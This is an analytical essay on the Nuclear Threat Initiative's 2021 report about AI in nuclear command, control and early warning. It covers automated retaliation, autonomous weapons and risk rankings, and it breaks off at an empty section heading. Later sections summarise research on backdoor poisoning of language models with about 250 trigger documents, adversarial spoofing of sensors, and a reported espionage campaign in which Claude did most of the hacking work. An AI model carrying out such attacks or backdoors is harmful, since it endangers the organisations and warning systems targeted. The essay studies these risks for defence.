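# The Nuclear Threat Initiative's 2021 report on artificial intelligence in nuclear weapon systems

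## The report and the warning systems it examines

States with nuclear weapons depend on a network of sensors, communication links, command posts, people and procedures to detect an attack, decide how to respond and send orders to their forces. This network is usually called nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). In August 2021 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, published Hruby and Miller's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper on where AI might be used in NC3 and the weapons it controls. Hruby and Miller (2021) concluded that AI in nuclear systems is neither all good nor all bad, and that some use of it looks inevitable.

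The paper has 44 numbered pages, the last eight of them endnotes, and is divided into three parts. The short first part describes the features of AI that matter for nuclear weapons. The second, which makes up most of the text, examines possible uses in NC3 and in autonomous weapons, and ranks five of them by benefit, risk and effect on stability. The third makes recommendations. Hruby and Miller considered only uses they could imagine in the near term (0–5 years) and the mid term (5–10 years). The first period ended in August 2026 and the second runs to 2031, so readers can already check some of their expectations.

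Jill Hruby and M. Nina Miller wrote the paper. Hruby is a mechanical engineer who, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), spent 34 years at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government nuclear weapons laboratory, and directed it from July 2015 to May 2017. She began the paper as an NTI fellow. In July 2021, a month before it was published, the Senate confirmed her as head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US nuclear weapons agency. Miller began work on the paper as an NTI intern in 2019 and was a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when it was published. Despite Hruby's background, the paper draws on open sources and is not a statement of US policy.

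Those sources offered little, and Hruby and Miller state that they hypothesised most of the uses from what they knew of AI and nuclear systems. They found little open description of nuclear work in Russia or China, and the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center listed none among its published research priorities. The few exceptions included press reports of Pathfinder, an AI system for combining data from military, commercial and government sensors to help with early warning. The paper is best read as informed conjecture about what nuclear states might do with AI. Hruby and Miller could not tell whether nuclear uses of AI were developing more slowly than other military uses or only more secretly.

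### What NC3 has to do

Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, list the five functions the Pentagon assigns to the NC3 network. It monitors the situation, supports planning and decision-making, directs the forces (which includes preventing unauthorised use), and manages their training, upkeep and readiness. The Pentagon also holds the network to what specialists call the "always/never" requirement. Crews must always be able to carry out the president's launch order, whatever damage the country has suffered, and a weapon must never go off by accident or without the president's authority.

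These demands conflict, and much of the argument about AI in NC3 is about that conflict. Automation that makes retaliation more certain helps meet the "always" demand, but it may also create a new way for a launch to happen without an order.

The armed services built the US network piece by piece from the 1950s rather than as a single system, starting with a line of radars across the Arctic to detect Soviet bombers. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) gives an estimate of 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems. Anyone adding AI would therefore add it to particular components, some of them decades old, and the consequences would depend heavily on which ones.

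### A missile warning in the United States

Most of the paper's difficult cases concern early warning, the part of NC3 that detects a launch, raises the alert and works out what is coming and where it will land. If an adversary fired an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) at the United States, the first sign would be heat from its exhaust, which infrared satellites would detect within minutes of liftoff. The detection would trigger an alert at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian command in Colorado.

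Analysts at NORAD then have to establish whether the alert is genuine. A 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for US nuclear forces, describes this work in unusual detail, though newer orders may have replaced it. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines the redacted text. The instruction divides warning into three jobs. Detection means picking out a launch from background noise such as the aurora or solar glare. Discrimination means working out from the location and heading whether the launch threatens the United States or its interests, and notification means passing the result to the command centres.

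The drafters also accepted that the system will sometimes be wrong. Operators can adjust the balance between catching every launch and issuing false reports, but they cannot eliminate false reports. For short-range missiles aimed at forces overseas, US commanders tolerate more false alarms to get faster warnings, which makes sense when the usual response is to take cover. They do not make that trade for warnings of an attack on the United States itself, where a false alarm could contribute to a decision to use nuclear weapons.

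The main protection against error is a second sensor of a different kind. As the missile coasts through the middle of its flight, it comes into view of large ground radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom. Analysts compare the radar track with the satellite detection and check the calculated path and likely target. The Congressional Research Service defines this practice, dual phenomenology, as drawing on two independent sources that work on different physical principles. A single disturbance is unlikely to cause errors in both. For example, solar glare may look like a rocket plume on an infrared sensor, but radar would show no missile. Confirmation is delayed because the radars cannot detect a missile until it rises into their line of sight.

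The analysts pass the warning to military and political leaders only if they believe the threat is real, and they do so quickly. Computers do much of the work before that point. The radars, for instance, operate semi-automatically, and Hruby and Miller describe the trained staff who run them as a final check on validity. But in the US system, a person has to accept the warning before it reaches the president.

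### The time left to decide

Hruby and Miller put the time for a decision in an ICBM attack at about 15 minutes but do not show how they arrived at the figure, which may be too high. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) on the command of nuclear forces, a missile from Russian territory would take around 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the US coast perhaps half that, or about 15 minutes. Identifying the attack, assessing it, conferring, deciding and launching would all have to fit within the flight time. Analysts estimate that this leaves the president under 10 minutes to take in the warning, weigh the options and choose, a figure repeated in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). The estimates may differ partly because Hruby and Miller were counting the leadership's whole deliberation and not only the president's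 share of it.

The deadline exists because the United States keeps the option of launch under attack, which means firing its own missiles after it detects an attack but before the attack lands. If the president waits, the attack could destroy missiles in their silos or the command network that would carry the order. But launching early could start a nuclear war over a false alarm, and the missiles cannot be called back. Some analysts outside the government argue for giving up the option for this reason. A state is under less pressure if it trusts its second strike, meaning its ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, because it can wait to see whether the attack is real.

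Hruby and Miller assess each use of AI by its benefits, its risks and its effect on strategic stability. Strategic stability exists when no nuclear state has a strong reason to strike first in a crisis or to race for more weapons. An AI system that works as intended could therefore still reduce stability if it made a rival fear losing its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

Hruby and Miller follow the long-standing view that stability improves when a country that might launch under attack has more time to decide. Software that analyses sensor data faster could provide some of that time. In an endnote, however, they cite a 2019 study by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research organisation. It found that speeding up early warning would probably cost more and achieve less than other ways of gaining time, such as preparing senior advisers better or making US nuclear forces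 harder to destroy. This qualification is substantial enough to belong in the main text, because saving time is one of the main reasons for putting AI into early warning.

### The Russian procedure

Russia also combines infrared satellites with ground radars. When its system registers a launch, it sends a warning to the leadership automatically, rather than through analysts as in Colorado. An officer on duty reports through a separate channel that the warning has gone out, and can argue that it is a mistake and should go no further.

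Hruby and Miller took this account from Ryabikhin (2019), *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*. According to Ryabikhin, the chief designers wanted as much automation as possible because they believed that highly qualified professionals had written the decision algorithm and others had verified it repeatedly, whereas an operator had less training and might be in any emotional state. They had at first planned to give operators a visual channel for judging what the satellites detected, but later dropped it. However, Ryabikhin points out that nobody can foresee every natural event or provocation and write it into an algorithm, and that the process as a whole cannot run without people.

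The best-known Soviet false alarm supports having a human officer assess warnings. In September 1983 the satellite system indicated that the United States had launched several missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, looked for visual confirmation, judged the alarm false and reported this to the command centre above him. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) recounts the episode. Podvig is less certain than Hruby and Miller about how warnings are passed up the chain of command. He writes that lower command centres may have to evaluate and confirm an alarm before it reaches the General Staff. It is also possible that only the most serious alarms, such as "a massive launch", are passed on automatically and evaluated afterwards.

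Podvig describes what happens after the warning arrives, which the paper's comparison leaves out. In the Soviet procedure, the leaders would confer and could issue a preliminary command, which opened the channels for a launch order but did not itself order a launch. The General Staff would then wait for positive confirmation of the attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. This long pause before a launch made it acceptable for the initial alarm to be automatic. In the US arrangement, more of the caution lies in checking the warning, and the president has a few minutes to decide.

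It is uncertain whether Russia still works this way. In its 2020 doctrine, Russia reserved the right to use nuclear weapons if it received reliable data that ballistic missiles were on their way, which the US would call launch under attack. In 2024 it widened the wording to cover a massive launch of other air and space weapons. Podvig thinks the basic operations have probably stayed the same, because Soviet planners' reasons for waiting still apply. If he is right, gaining a few minutes from faster software would matter less to Moscow than to Washington.

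### Kinds of AI and the place of people

Hruby and Miller define AI as computer processes that perform functions people usually complete, and they divide present systems into two kinds. One is rules-based AI, in which people write "if–then" instructions in advance. Aircraft autopilots and nuclear power plant control systems work this way. In early warning, a rule might trigger an alert if a heat source is brighter than a set level and climbs for a set number of seconds. Engineers can read and test such a rule, but it does not help in situations they did not foresee.

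Machine learning uses few hand-written rules. Engineers give an algorithm many examples, and it finds patterns that separate one category from another. A warning system might learn from recordings of launches, fires and solar glare, then estimate the probability that a new signal comes from a missile. It can find relationships that no engineer could write down. But its answers are probabilistic, and even its builders may be unable to explain them. Bad data can also mislead it, whether by accident or through an adversary's poisoning or spoofing. For such reasons, Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green, whom Hruby and Miller cite, expected AI in nuclear systems to be mostly rules-based.

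The paper predates today's language models and the agents built on them, and Hruby and Miller reported a common belief that more general AI was a decade or two from maturity. As of December 2026, general-purpose models often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, work as agents alone or in large teams, and have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Hruby and Miller described machine learning as a way of sorting data into categories, which covers only part of what a military could now use.

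Hruby and Miller distinguish three degrees of human involvement. A person is in the loop when making the final decision, on the loop when supervising a system that acts, and out of the loop when the system runs with full autonomy. The terms are clearest when applied to a single step rather than to NC3 as a whole. The Russian officer who can object to a warning but does not release it is roughly on the loop for that step, even though people still make the decision to launch. In February 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of US Northern Command, recommended a similar arrangement to Congress, with people on the loop rather than in it for detecting nuclear missiles, to gain the speed of machines. A country could do this and still keep a promise that only a human will ever order a launch, but that person could be acting on a warning that no analyst had approved.

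## How the report ranks uses of AI by benefit, risk and stability

Hruby and Miller combine their judgements of benefit, risk and stability in a chart near the end of the paper's second part. The horizontal axis shows risk, meaning how badly a use of AI might fail or be attacked, and the vertical axis shows benefit. The colour of each box shows the effect on stability, from green (most likely stabilising) through yellow and orange (needing careful thought) to red (most likely destabilising). The axes have no numbers, so the order is rough, and Hruby and Miller explain their reasons in the text.

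| Use of AI | Main benefit | Technical risk | Effect on stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable communication | Stops cyberattacks and routes messages around damage | Lowest | Likely stabilising |
| Decision support | Gives leaders a fuller picture and possible responses | Relatively low | Likely stabilising |
| Early warning | Speeds up warning and tells missiles from decoys or noise | Significant | Likely stabilising with today's sensors if the risks are managed; mixed or destabilising with new sensor networks |
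| Automated retaliatory launch | Ensures retaliation even if leaders are dead | Highest in NC3 | Most destabilising |
| Fully autonomous nuclear weapons | Fly or swim long routes around defences | High | Destabilising |

### Communication and decision support

NC3 depends on messages getting through. AI could detect intruders in the network and respond automatically, much as spam filters and antivirus programs do. It could also monitor the links and reroute messages when some fail. Hruby and Miller think rerouting would be stabilising because nuclear and conventional forces increasingly share communication systems, so a conventional strike could cut nuclear links by accident. If the network recovered quickly, leaders would have less reason to escalate.

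This use has dangers too. An intruder who subverted the AI might hide a real launch or insert a fake one, and if only one nuclear state had a strong cyber defence, that could unsettle the others. Hruby and Miller advise militaries to try such tools in less dangerous systems first.

Decision support covers two tasks. The first is situational awareness, which means combining reports from many sources into a picture of what is happening. This could calm a crisis, for instance by showing that there was panic on social media but no massive attack. The second is suggesting responses and predicting what an adversary would do next, perhaps by having an AI system play out the conflict against itself. Hruby and Miller are less sure that the second task needs AI. For example, estimating the effects of a nuclear strike in the day's weather takes sophisticated calculation but not necessarily machine learning.

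AI could also influence nuclear decisions from outside NC3. In 2020 General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that NC3 and the Pentagon's planned command network for conventional forces would have to share information with each other. A mistaken AI analysis in the conventional network could reach nuclear commanders even if NC3 contained no AI.

The paper is inconsistent about the risk of using AI for decision support. The executive summary calls this use relatively low risk and likely stabilising, but the text beside the chart groups it with early warning as needing close attention to its risks and effects on stability. The second view is easier to defend. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argues that AI is safer where people can check its output against known facts. They can do that for many optimisation tasks, but not for a recommended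 course of action or a judgement about an enemy's intentions.

### Automated retaliatory launch

Hruby and Miller recommend avoiding automated retaliation altogether because an error could start a nuclear war. They also find it hard to see why a nuclear war would be better fought at machine speed when the weapons exist mainly to deter one. The long-standing argument for automating retaliation is that a state has less reason to strike first if it knows the reply is certain.

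The only known precedent is Perimeter, often called the "Dead Hand" in the West, which Hruby and Miller say the Soviet Union deployed in 1986. If its sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and it had lost contact with the leadership, it would wait for a set period during which someone could deactivate it. It would then transfer launch authority to duty officers in an underground bunker, who could fire rockets that would broadcast launch codes to missile silos. On this account, Perimeter automates the transfer of authority, but people still decide whether to launch. However, Horowitz (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that there is disagreement about how Perimeter worked and whether it was ever fully deployed.

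The system could go wrong even with officers in the bunker. Anthony Barrett, a risk researcher whom Hruby and Miller cite, suggested that it might mistake a meteorite strike for a US attack, or react to a terrorist attack that cut communication lines.

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two military educators, argued for a US equivalent in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019). They wrote that US NC3 dates from a period when Soviet missiles would have come from deep inside Soviet territory, leaving time to react, and that Russian and Chinese modernisation is rapidly shrinking that time. They proposed an AI system that would detect an attack and direct US forces according to decisions made in advance. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, a report for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, described this as giving AI control over the launch button.

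The comparison with Perimeter makes the proposal look milder than it is. Perimeter waits for nuclear explosions, but a system meant to respond before missiles land would presumably have to act on warning alone, which would expose it to every kind of false alarm that warning systems produce. Retired Admiral James Winnefeld suggested a slower way to guard against the president's death. While missiles appeared to be in flight, the president would say what US forces should do if the attack proved real and killed the president. They would carry out the order only after several confirmed nuclear explosions and a delay of some hours.

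Lin writes that nobody has seriously proposed entrusting the launch decision to a computer. This is hard to reconcile with Lowther and McGiffin's plan, unless the president's advance instructions count as the decision. Few analysts want such a system. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, a commentary from the conservative Heritage Foundation, Peters (2026) concludes that the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits. Peters still wants the Pentagon to use AI to study how conflicts escalate. This is close to Hruby and Miller's ranking, in which decision support is acceptable but automated launch is not.

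### Fully autonomous nuclear weapons

The paper defines an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without meaningful human control. No nuclear weapon met that definition in 2021. A ballistic missile steers itself, but towards a target that people chose beforehand. The closest were two nuclear-powered Russian systems that President Putin announced in 2018, the Poseidon underwater vehicle and the Burevestnik cruise missile. Hruby and Miller thought Poseidon was probably only semi-autonomous, since a weapon with such a large yield has little need to find a precise target.

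Autonomy could give a state more confidence in its second strike, because a weapon that manoeuvres around defences is harder to stop. Horowitz adds that uncrewed aircraft or submarines that can stay out for months could reassure a country with few nuclear platforms. But an adversary may assume the worst about a weapon that can loiter or change course. An attacker might also mislead it with false GPS signals, as researchers have done with drones. Hruby and Miller conclude that states should consider banning fully autonomous nuclear weapons, while leaving room for some semi-autonomous functions as the technology matures.

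Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, two nuclear policy experts, had suggested banning or limiting only those fully autonomous nuclear weapons that nobody could recall or redirect in a crisis. This addresses the danger directly, since a recallable weapon gives leaders a chance to correct a mistake. Hruby and Miller thought the idea might deserve consideration later, but they considered a ban on full autonomy more prudent for now and probably easier to verify.

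The claim about verification is doubtful. Lin points out that satellites can be used to count silos and submarines but not to examine software, and that even on-site inspectors could be deceived about what a computer's code is for. Hruby and Miller could not establish from open sources how autonomous Poseidon was. Inspectors would need much better access to tell a forbidden version from a permitted one. The ban would still be easy to accept, because under the paper's definition no state would have to give up an existing weapon.

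### Early warning, the hard case

The report's assessment of AI in early warning depends on which sensors the AI works with. The simplest system would use today's infrared satellites and ground radars. AI could analyse their signals faster, compare a heat signature with those of known launches and add intelligence from other sources. It might also distinguish missiles from decoys or natural phenomena more reliably than people can. Hruby and Miller judge that this would probably be stabilising, if the risks are managed, because leaders would have better information and more time.

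The risk depends partly on how AI gives leaders more time. In one scenario in the paper, satellites detect a launch from a site where analysts had already seen preparations, and the warning goes out before radar confirms it. Leaders could begin deliberating at once and adjust if radar did not confirm the launch. But some of the extra minutes would come from moving the radar check after the alarm, when leaders might already be considering a launch of their own. Faster software that kept the radar check before the alarm would be safer, though it would probably save less time.

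Leaders can also gain time in other ways. The Institute for Defense Analyses study that Hruby and Miller cite in an endnote also recommended better warning before a launch and better assessment after an attack. None of the study's alternatives to faster warning depends on a machine classifying an incoming missile correctly within minutes. If the study is right, the United States could get the main benefit of AI in early warning by other means, with less risk. The chart doesn't show this because it compares uses of AI only with one another.

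Hypersonic glide vehicles manoeuvre and fly lower than ballistic missiles, so ground radars detect them late and their targets are hard to predict. The Pentagon was considering a network of dozens to hundreds of satellites to track them, which would produce more data than people could process in time. An AI system could compare each vehicle's observed path with the flight characteristics of known missiles and estimate where it might go. Longer tracking would improve the estimate but leave less time to decide.

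The United States would regard such tracking as a way to recover lost warning time. Russia would probably see it as a threat, since it says it built nuclear hypersonic missiles to get past US missile defences, and data good enough to predict a missile's target might also guide an interceptor. Russia could respond with more weapons or new kinds of weapon. The two countries could therefore disagree about whether the system was stabilising, even if it never made a mistake.

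AI that searches satellite images for mobile missile launchers would be even more troubling. China and North Korea rely on moving these launchers to protect their retaliatory forces, and Russia also has many of them. A state that feared losing its launchers might build more missiles, plan to launch on warning or even strike first. Hruby and Miller warn that combining this ability with better missile tracking could be seriously destabilising.

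Analysts disagree about whether AI can threaten these forces. Horowitz argues that after finding the launchers, an attacker would have to track them all at once across a large country, send their positions to its own forces and hit them before they moved, while the defender tried to hide them. Tracking submarines would also require advances in batteries, small electronics and underwater communication. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, is more worried and argues that a large lead in AI could end the long period in which no nuclear power could disarm another without suffering devastating retaliation.

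Horowitz's doubts rest partly on the pace of technology, and he accepts that the danger would grow if AI and related fields advanced faster than most experts assumed. AI has done so in at least one area he mentions, mathematical research. He cites a 2017 survey in which the average AI researcher expected machines to need about 45 years to do such research on their own, but by late 2026 they were settling famous open problems. The physical obstacles to a reliable disarming strike have not diminished in the same way, so one still looks difficult. But RAND researchers Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn, whom Hruby and Miller cite, noted that AI tracking need only seem capable to be destabilising.

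### Testing the ranking

The paper's executive summary and chart obscure much of this analysis. The summary gives a verdict on four uses but only mentions the fifth, early warning, as a possible use. The chart puts missile detection, attack characterisation and the search for launch preparations in one box with one colour. Two boxes would have represented the argument better, because the text treats the first two tasks as probably helpful with existing sensors and the third as destabilising.

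The condition "if the risks are managed" is a bigger problem. To manage them, Hruby and Miller want AI that operators can understand, along with continuous testing and validation, but they write on the same page that neither such systems nor the test protocols yet exist. Their favourable verdict was therefore about a system that nobody could build in 2021. Validation remains difficult. Horowitz says doubts about whether the US military can fully validate AI in critical systems are a key obstacle to its adoption. He finds this somewhat reassuring, because militaries want their systems to work and have good reason to hold back those they cannot trust.

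Horowitz also thinks the danger of a given use changes over time. People may trust a new technology too much at first and too little after some failures, but with experience their expectations should come to match its performance. The same warning system could be dangerous at first and useful later, which a chart with fixed positions cannot show.

Horowitz, though, sees a state's confidence in its second strike as the deciding factor. A country that expects its forces to survive an attack can avoid risky automation. One that fears losing them, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, may accept a less reliable machine to gain speed. Horowitz admits that there is not yet enough evidence to test this.

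Hruby and Miller quote an earlier version of this argument in an endnote on automated launch, and they observe that better sensors could push vulnerable states towards automating retaliation. The boxes on the chart are therefore connected, since one country's search for mobile launchers, which the chart counts under early warning, could lead another country to build a "dead hand".

Lin reaches a similar conclusion by considering nuclear posture, meaning a state's forces, doctrine and command arrangements. A false warning is most dangerous to a country with missiles it must launch quickly or lose. If the United States gave up its silo-based missiles, an error by a warning system would matter less, whether or not the system used AI.

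Lin would also replace the single measure of risk with six conditions. An application is less risky if:

- mistakes would have minor consequences
- companies are developing something similar
- people have time to review the output
- they can check it against the facts
- the rest of the system can run without it
- some independent safeguard can limit the damage if it fails

Lin thinks these conditions are too different to combine into one score, but the more of them an application meets, the more sense it makes. Early warning does badly on the first and third, however accurate it is. It may meet the fifth if AI only supplements the existing checks. CNAS, a Washington think tank, similarly asks in *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025) whether an AI system becomes a single point of failure. An engineer or a minister can use these lists to see what to change, though they are less striking than a chart.

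*Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024), an article on the defence website War on the Rocks, makes a more ambitious proposal that nuclear states agree on a maximum probability of accidental launch, for example under 1 in 10,000,000 per year. Saltini and Pan borrow the idea from civil nuclear power. By 1986 the US regulator had set a benchmark for large radioactive releases of less than 1 in 1,000,000 per year of reactor operation, and engineers had some freedom in how to meet it.

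The calculation uses an event tree, which starts with a fault and follows each way it might be caught or missed. In an invented example, an AI system produces false threat data once a year. Backup systems miss the error one time in 1,000, and operators then miss it one time in 100. Multiplying these gives a risk of 1 in 100,000 per year, which is 100 times the proposed limit. If the operators usually defer to the machine and miss half of the errors that reach them, the risk rises to 1 in 2,000. Both cases include human operators, which is why Saltini and Pan think a promise of human control is not enough.

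Nuclear weapons have existed for about eight decades, which is far too short a time to confirm a rate of one accident in ten million years. Any figure would therefore depend heavily on estimates of how people and software behave in situations that have hardly ever occurred. Saltini and Pan concede that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, but think that trying would still expose the weakness of existing promises. The limit would also cover only accidents, so an AI system that found every mobile launcher without error could easily meet it and still push a rival towards striking first.

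Events so far fit the lower-risk end of the ranking fairly well. In War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024), Paul Scharre and Michael Depp argued that AI, properly implemented, could reduce nuclear risk by improving early warning and making second-strike forces more resilient. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026), they reported that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although work continued on cybersecurity for NC3, one of the two uses that Hruby and Miller had thought most likely to come first. The Pentagon was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and had used it to support intelligence analysis and planning for operations in Iran. Scharre and Depp also saw modest progress towards agreement on human control. The growth of AI in conventional planning makes Hruby and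 Miller's concern about errors passing into NC3 more pressing.

Hruby and Miller could reply to many of these criticisms that they never meant the ranking to be universal. They write that each use has to be judged in its geopolitical setting, and they do this when they describe how Washington and Moscow would view the same satellites. This is a fair defence of their verdicts on stability, which ought to vary from one rivalry to another. But it doesn't apply to the technical condition attached to early warning, because an untested system can mistake something harmless for a missile whatever the state of relations between the two countries, although the mistake would be more dangerous in a crisis.

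## How missing, poisoned or false data could mislead a warning system

Problems with data can mislead a warning system that relies on machine learning. Engineers may have too few real examples to train it on. An adversary may poison the training data so that the system learns something false, or spoof the system by feeding it false inputs once it is running. Hruby and Miller discuss these problems briefly. They document no case of anyone poisoning or spoofing a nuclear system, so any estimate of the danger has to rely on research on civilian AI.

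Future warning systems are more exposed to bad data than present ones. Missile warning relies on rule-based AI to identify launches, according to Mishra and Reiner's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025). Hand-written rules have no training data to poison, although false inputs can still make them give wrong results.

### Too few real launches

An AI system can fail abruptly in situations its rules or training did not cover, a problem engineers call brittle failure. Machine learning typically handles more conditions than hand-written rules do, but only if it has enough data. Data for training a warning system is scarce, because nobody has recordings of a nuclear missile attack and some new missiles have flown only a few times.

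Hruby and Miller expect engineers to fill gaps in the training data with simulated launches. For a little-tested ballistic missile, they could model how the rocket burns and calculate what an infrared sensor would detect. For a hypersonic missile, they would need design information and an accurate model of its flight, which the country that built it has good reason to keep secret. If the model is wrong, the AI will learn the error, and testing it on more simulated launches from the same model will not reveal the problem. There is even less data on failures of the warning system itself. Designers might also unknowingly build mistaken assumptions about an adversary's behavior into the rules or data.

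Satellites supply plenty of real data, but very little of it shows missiles. Space Systems Command, which develops and buys equipment for the US Space Force, reports more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. That works out to five or six real events a month. The false alarms are tracks for staff to sort through, not warnings to the president.

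The defence company Northrop Grumman has developed a machine-learning filter for this problem. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, explains that the filter judges whether an object is likely to be a missile from features such as its speed, shape and altitude. The trade publication C4ISRNET reported that the company was refining it for the Space-Based Infrared System, a group of US missile-warning satellites. Reim reported in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* that the filter removes 80% of false tracks from the system's satellites in geosynchronous orbit and was due to enter service in 2025. At that rate, 1,200 false tracks for each real one would fall to 240. Staff would have far fewer tracks to sort through, but more than 99% of them would still be false.

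Discarding a real missile would be the more dangerous error, and it is harder to test for. To be 95% confident that the filter discarded fewer than 1 in 1,000 real launches, the Space Force would, by a standard statistical rule, need to test it on about 3,000 real launches without it missing any. At roughly 65 a year, collecting that many would take about 46 years. Old recordings would shorten the wait, but they would tend to show older missiles. Developers therefore need simulations for testing as well as for training.

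### Poisoned training data

Hruby and Miller warn that poisoning is often hard to detect until the system makes a mistake. It can also take very little bad data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Alexandra Souly and colleagues trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They added documents to the training data that taught the models to produce gibberish after a particular phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, even though the largest model learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. For the largest model, the poisoned text was about 0.00016% of its training text.

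The experiment applies only partly to missile warning. Anyone can publish text that may end up in a language model's training data, but data on missile launches come from military sensors and simulations. An attacker would need help from an insider or supplier, or access to the network where the data are stored. Still, the experiment undermines the assumption that a large dataset will dilute a few bad examples. It also shows why ordinary testing can miss poisoning, because the models behaved normally until the phrase appeared in their input.

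Secrecy makes tampering harder, but it also means fewer people can notice when the data looks wrong. Hruby and Miller point out that machine learning has advanced through open communities that share large datasets, and that military developers may have to work with secret or slow feedback.

Attackers could reach the data through a cyberattack, and the 2021 paper is out of date on how attackers use AI. Hruby and Miller reported that attackers were trying to abuse defenders' AI systems, but that experts did not think attackers were yet successfully using AI to learn and improve their attacks. In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic described a much more advanced operation in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. A group that Anthropic judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's Claude model against about 30 organisations and got into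 a small number of them. The AI did 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in at a few decision points.

The targets were companies and government agencies, which are usually easier to reach than a nuclear command network. But Hruby and Miller note that even systems believed to be isolated may have weaknesses that let an intruder in. Contractors who write the software or prepare the training data may be even easier targets.

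### False inputs to a working system

Research on spoofing image classifiers goes back to at least 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues published *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They changed images too slightly for people to notice, but a neural network that had classified the originals correctly misclassified the altered versions. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. Networks with a different design or different training data also misclassified many of the altered images, so an attacker might not need a copy of the target system.

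Those changes were made to digital files, and fooling a sensor in the physical world is harder. In *Fooling Thermal Infrared Pedestrian Detectors in Real World Using Small Bulbs* (2021), Xiaopei Zhu and colleagues tested whether a person could hide from an infrared detector by holding a specially designed board. The detector's average precision, a score that reflects both missed people and false detections, fell by about 64% in digital tests but only 34% in real video. A blank board of the same size reduced the score by 15%, so much of the drop in real video came from the board covering part of the person.

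A missile would be much harder to disguise than a pedestrian. The attacker would have to control how a rocket's exhaust looked to a satellite tens of thousands of kilometres away, probably without testing the disguise on the real classifier. Even if this worked, radar could still detect the missile later. So although the experiment shows that infrared classifiers can also be fooled, it is little help in estimating how often such an attack would succeed against a missile warning system.

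Hruby and Miller describe scenarios in which an attacker hides or fakes a launch by tampering with images or signals. Hiding a launch is useful mainly to a country that is about to attack, and if the radars still work, it may only delay the warning. Faking one requires no missiles, and a third party might do it as a diversion. The state that received the false warning might also blame the wrong country and would have only minutes to discover the mistake.

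Spoofing could also help a state protect its own forces. Hruby and Miller mention "AI camouflage", which would hide mobile missile launchers from software that searches satellite images, and might be easier than hiding them from human analysts. A country that trusted its camouflage would have less reason to fear losing its second-strike capability, but the state searching for the launchers might be wrongly confident that it had found them all.

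### One AI system behind two sensors

Dual phenomenology, the use of two physically different sensors to confirm an attack, is meant to stop a single error from becoming a confirmed warning. It works less well if one AI system interprets the data from both sensors.

Some invented figures illustrate how much protection could be lost. Suppose a satellite and a radar each wrongly indicate a missile once in 1,000 cases, and their errors are independent. Both will be wrong together once in a million cases (1,000 × 1,000). If a single AI system interprets both sets of data, and something fools it into reporting a confirmed missile once in 10,000 cases, the chance of a joint error rises to roughly 1 in 10,000, about 100 times as high.

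In this example the AI system is ten times more reliable than either sensor, yet it removes most of the benefit of having two. Using it to correct the sensors' mistakes would hardly help, because those cause only about 1% of the remaining risk. The increase would be smaller if the sensors already shared some causes of error, such as a fault in the network that carries their data.

US programmes are moving towards combining data in this way. NORAD's Pathfinder draws on more than 300 sensors. Mishra and Reiner report that the data from these sensors used to stay in separate systems, and that Pathfinder has helped operators assess threats faster. Whether it weakens the independence of the sensors depends on how NORAD uses it. Analysts keep most of the protection that independent sensors give only if they can still check the satellite and radar data separately.

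The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, wants to go further, with software that combines satellite imagery, radar, live video and classified intelligence reports. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, reported the plans in September. Under DIU's call for proposals, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, the software must show results within 5 seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within 2. The output would go to human operators and directly to other machines, to drive automated command-and-control workflows. The call covers space and missile threats generally, not nuclear warning specifically, but the same design would raise the problem of relying on one system to interpret many sources wherever the military used it.

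One remedy is to have a separate system interpret each sensor's data and compare the results only at the end. Two neural networks might not be independent enough, since Szegedy and colleagues found that the same altered image could fool networks trained on different data. Pairing a neural network for one sensor with hand-written rules for the other would probably be safer. Hruby and Miller also suggest that hypersonic missiles might be tracked from space alone, using different types of satellite sensor as the two sources. That would preserve dual phenomenology only if the two types of data were interpreted separately.

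### Testing before and after deployment

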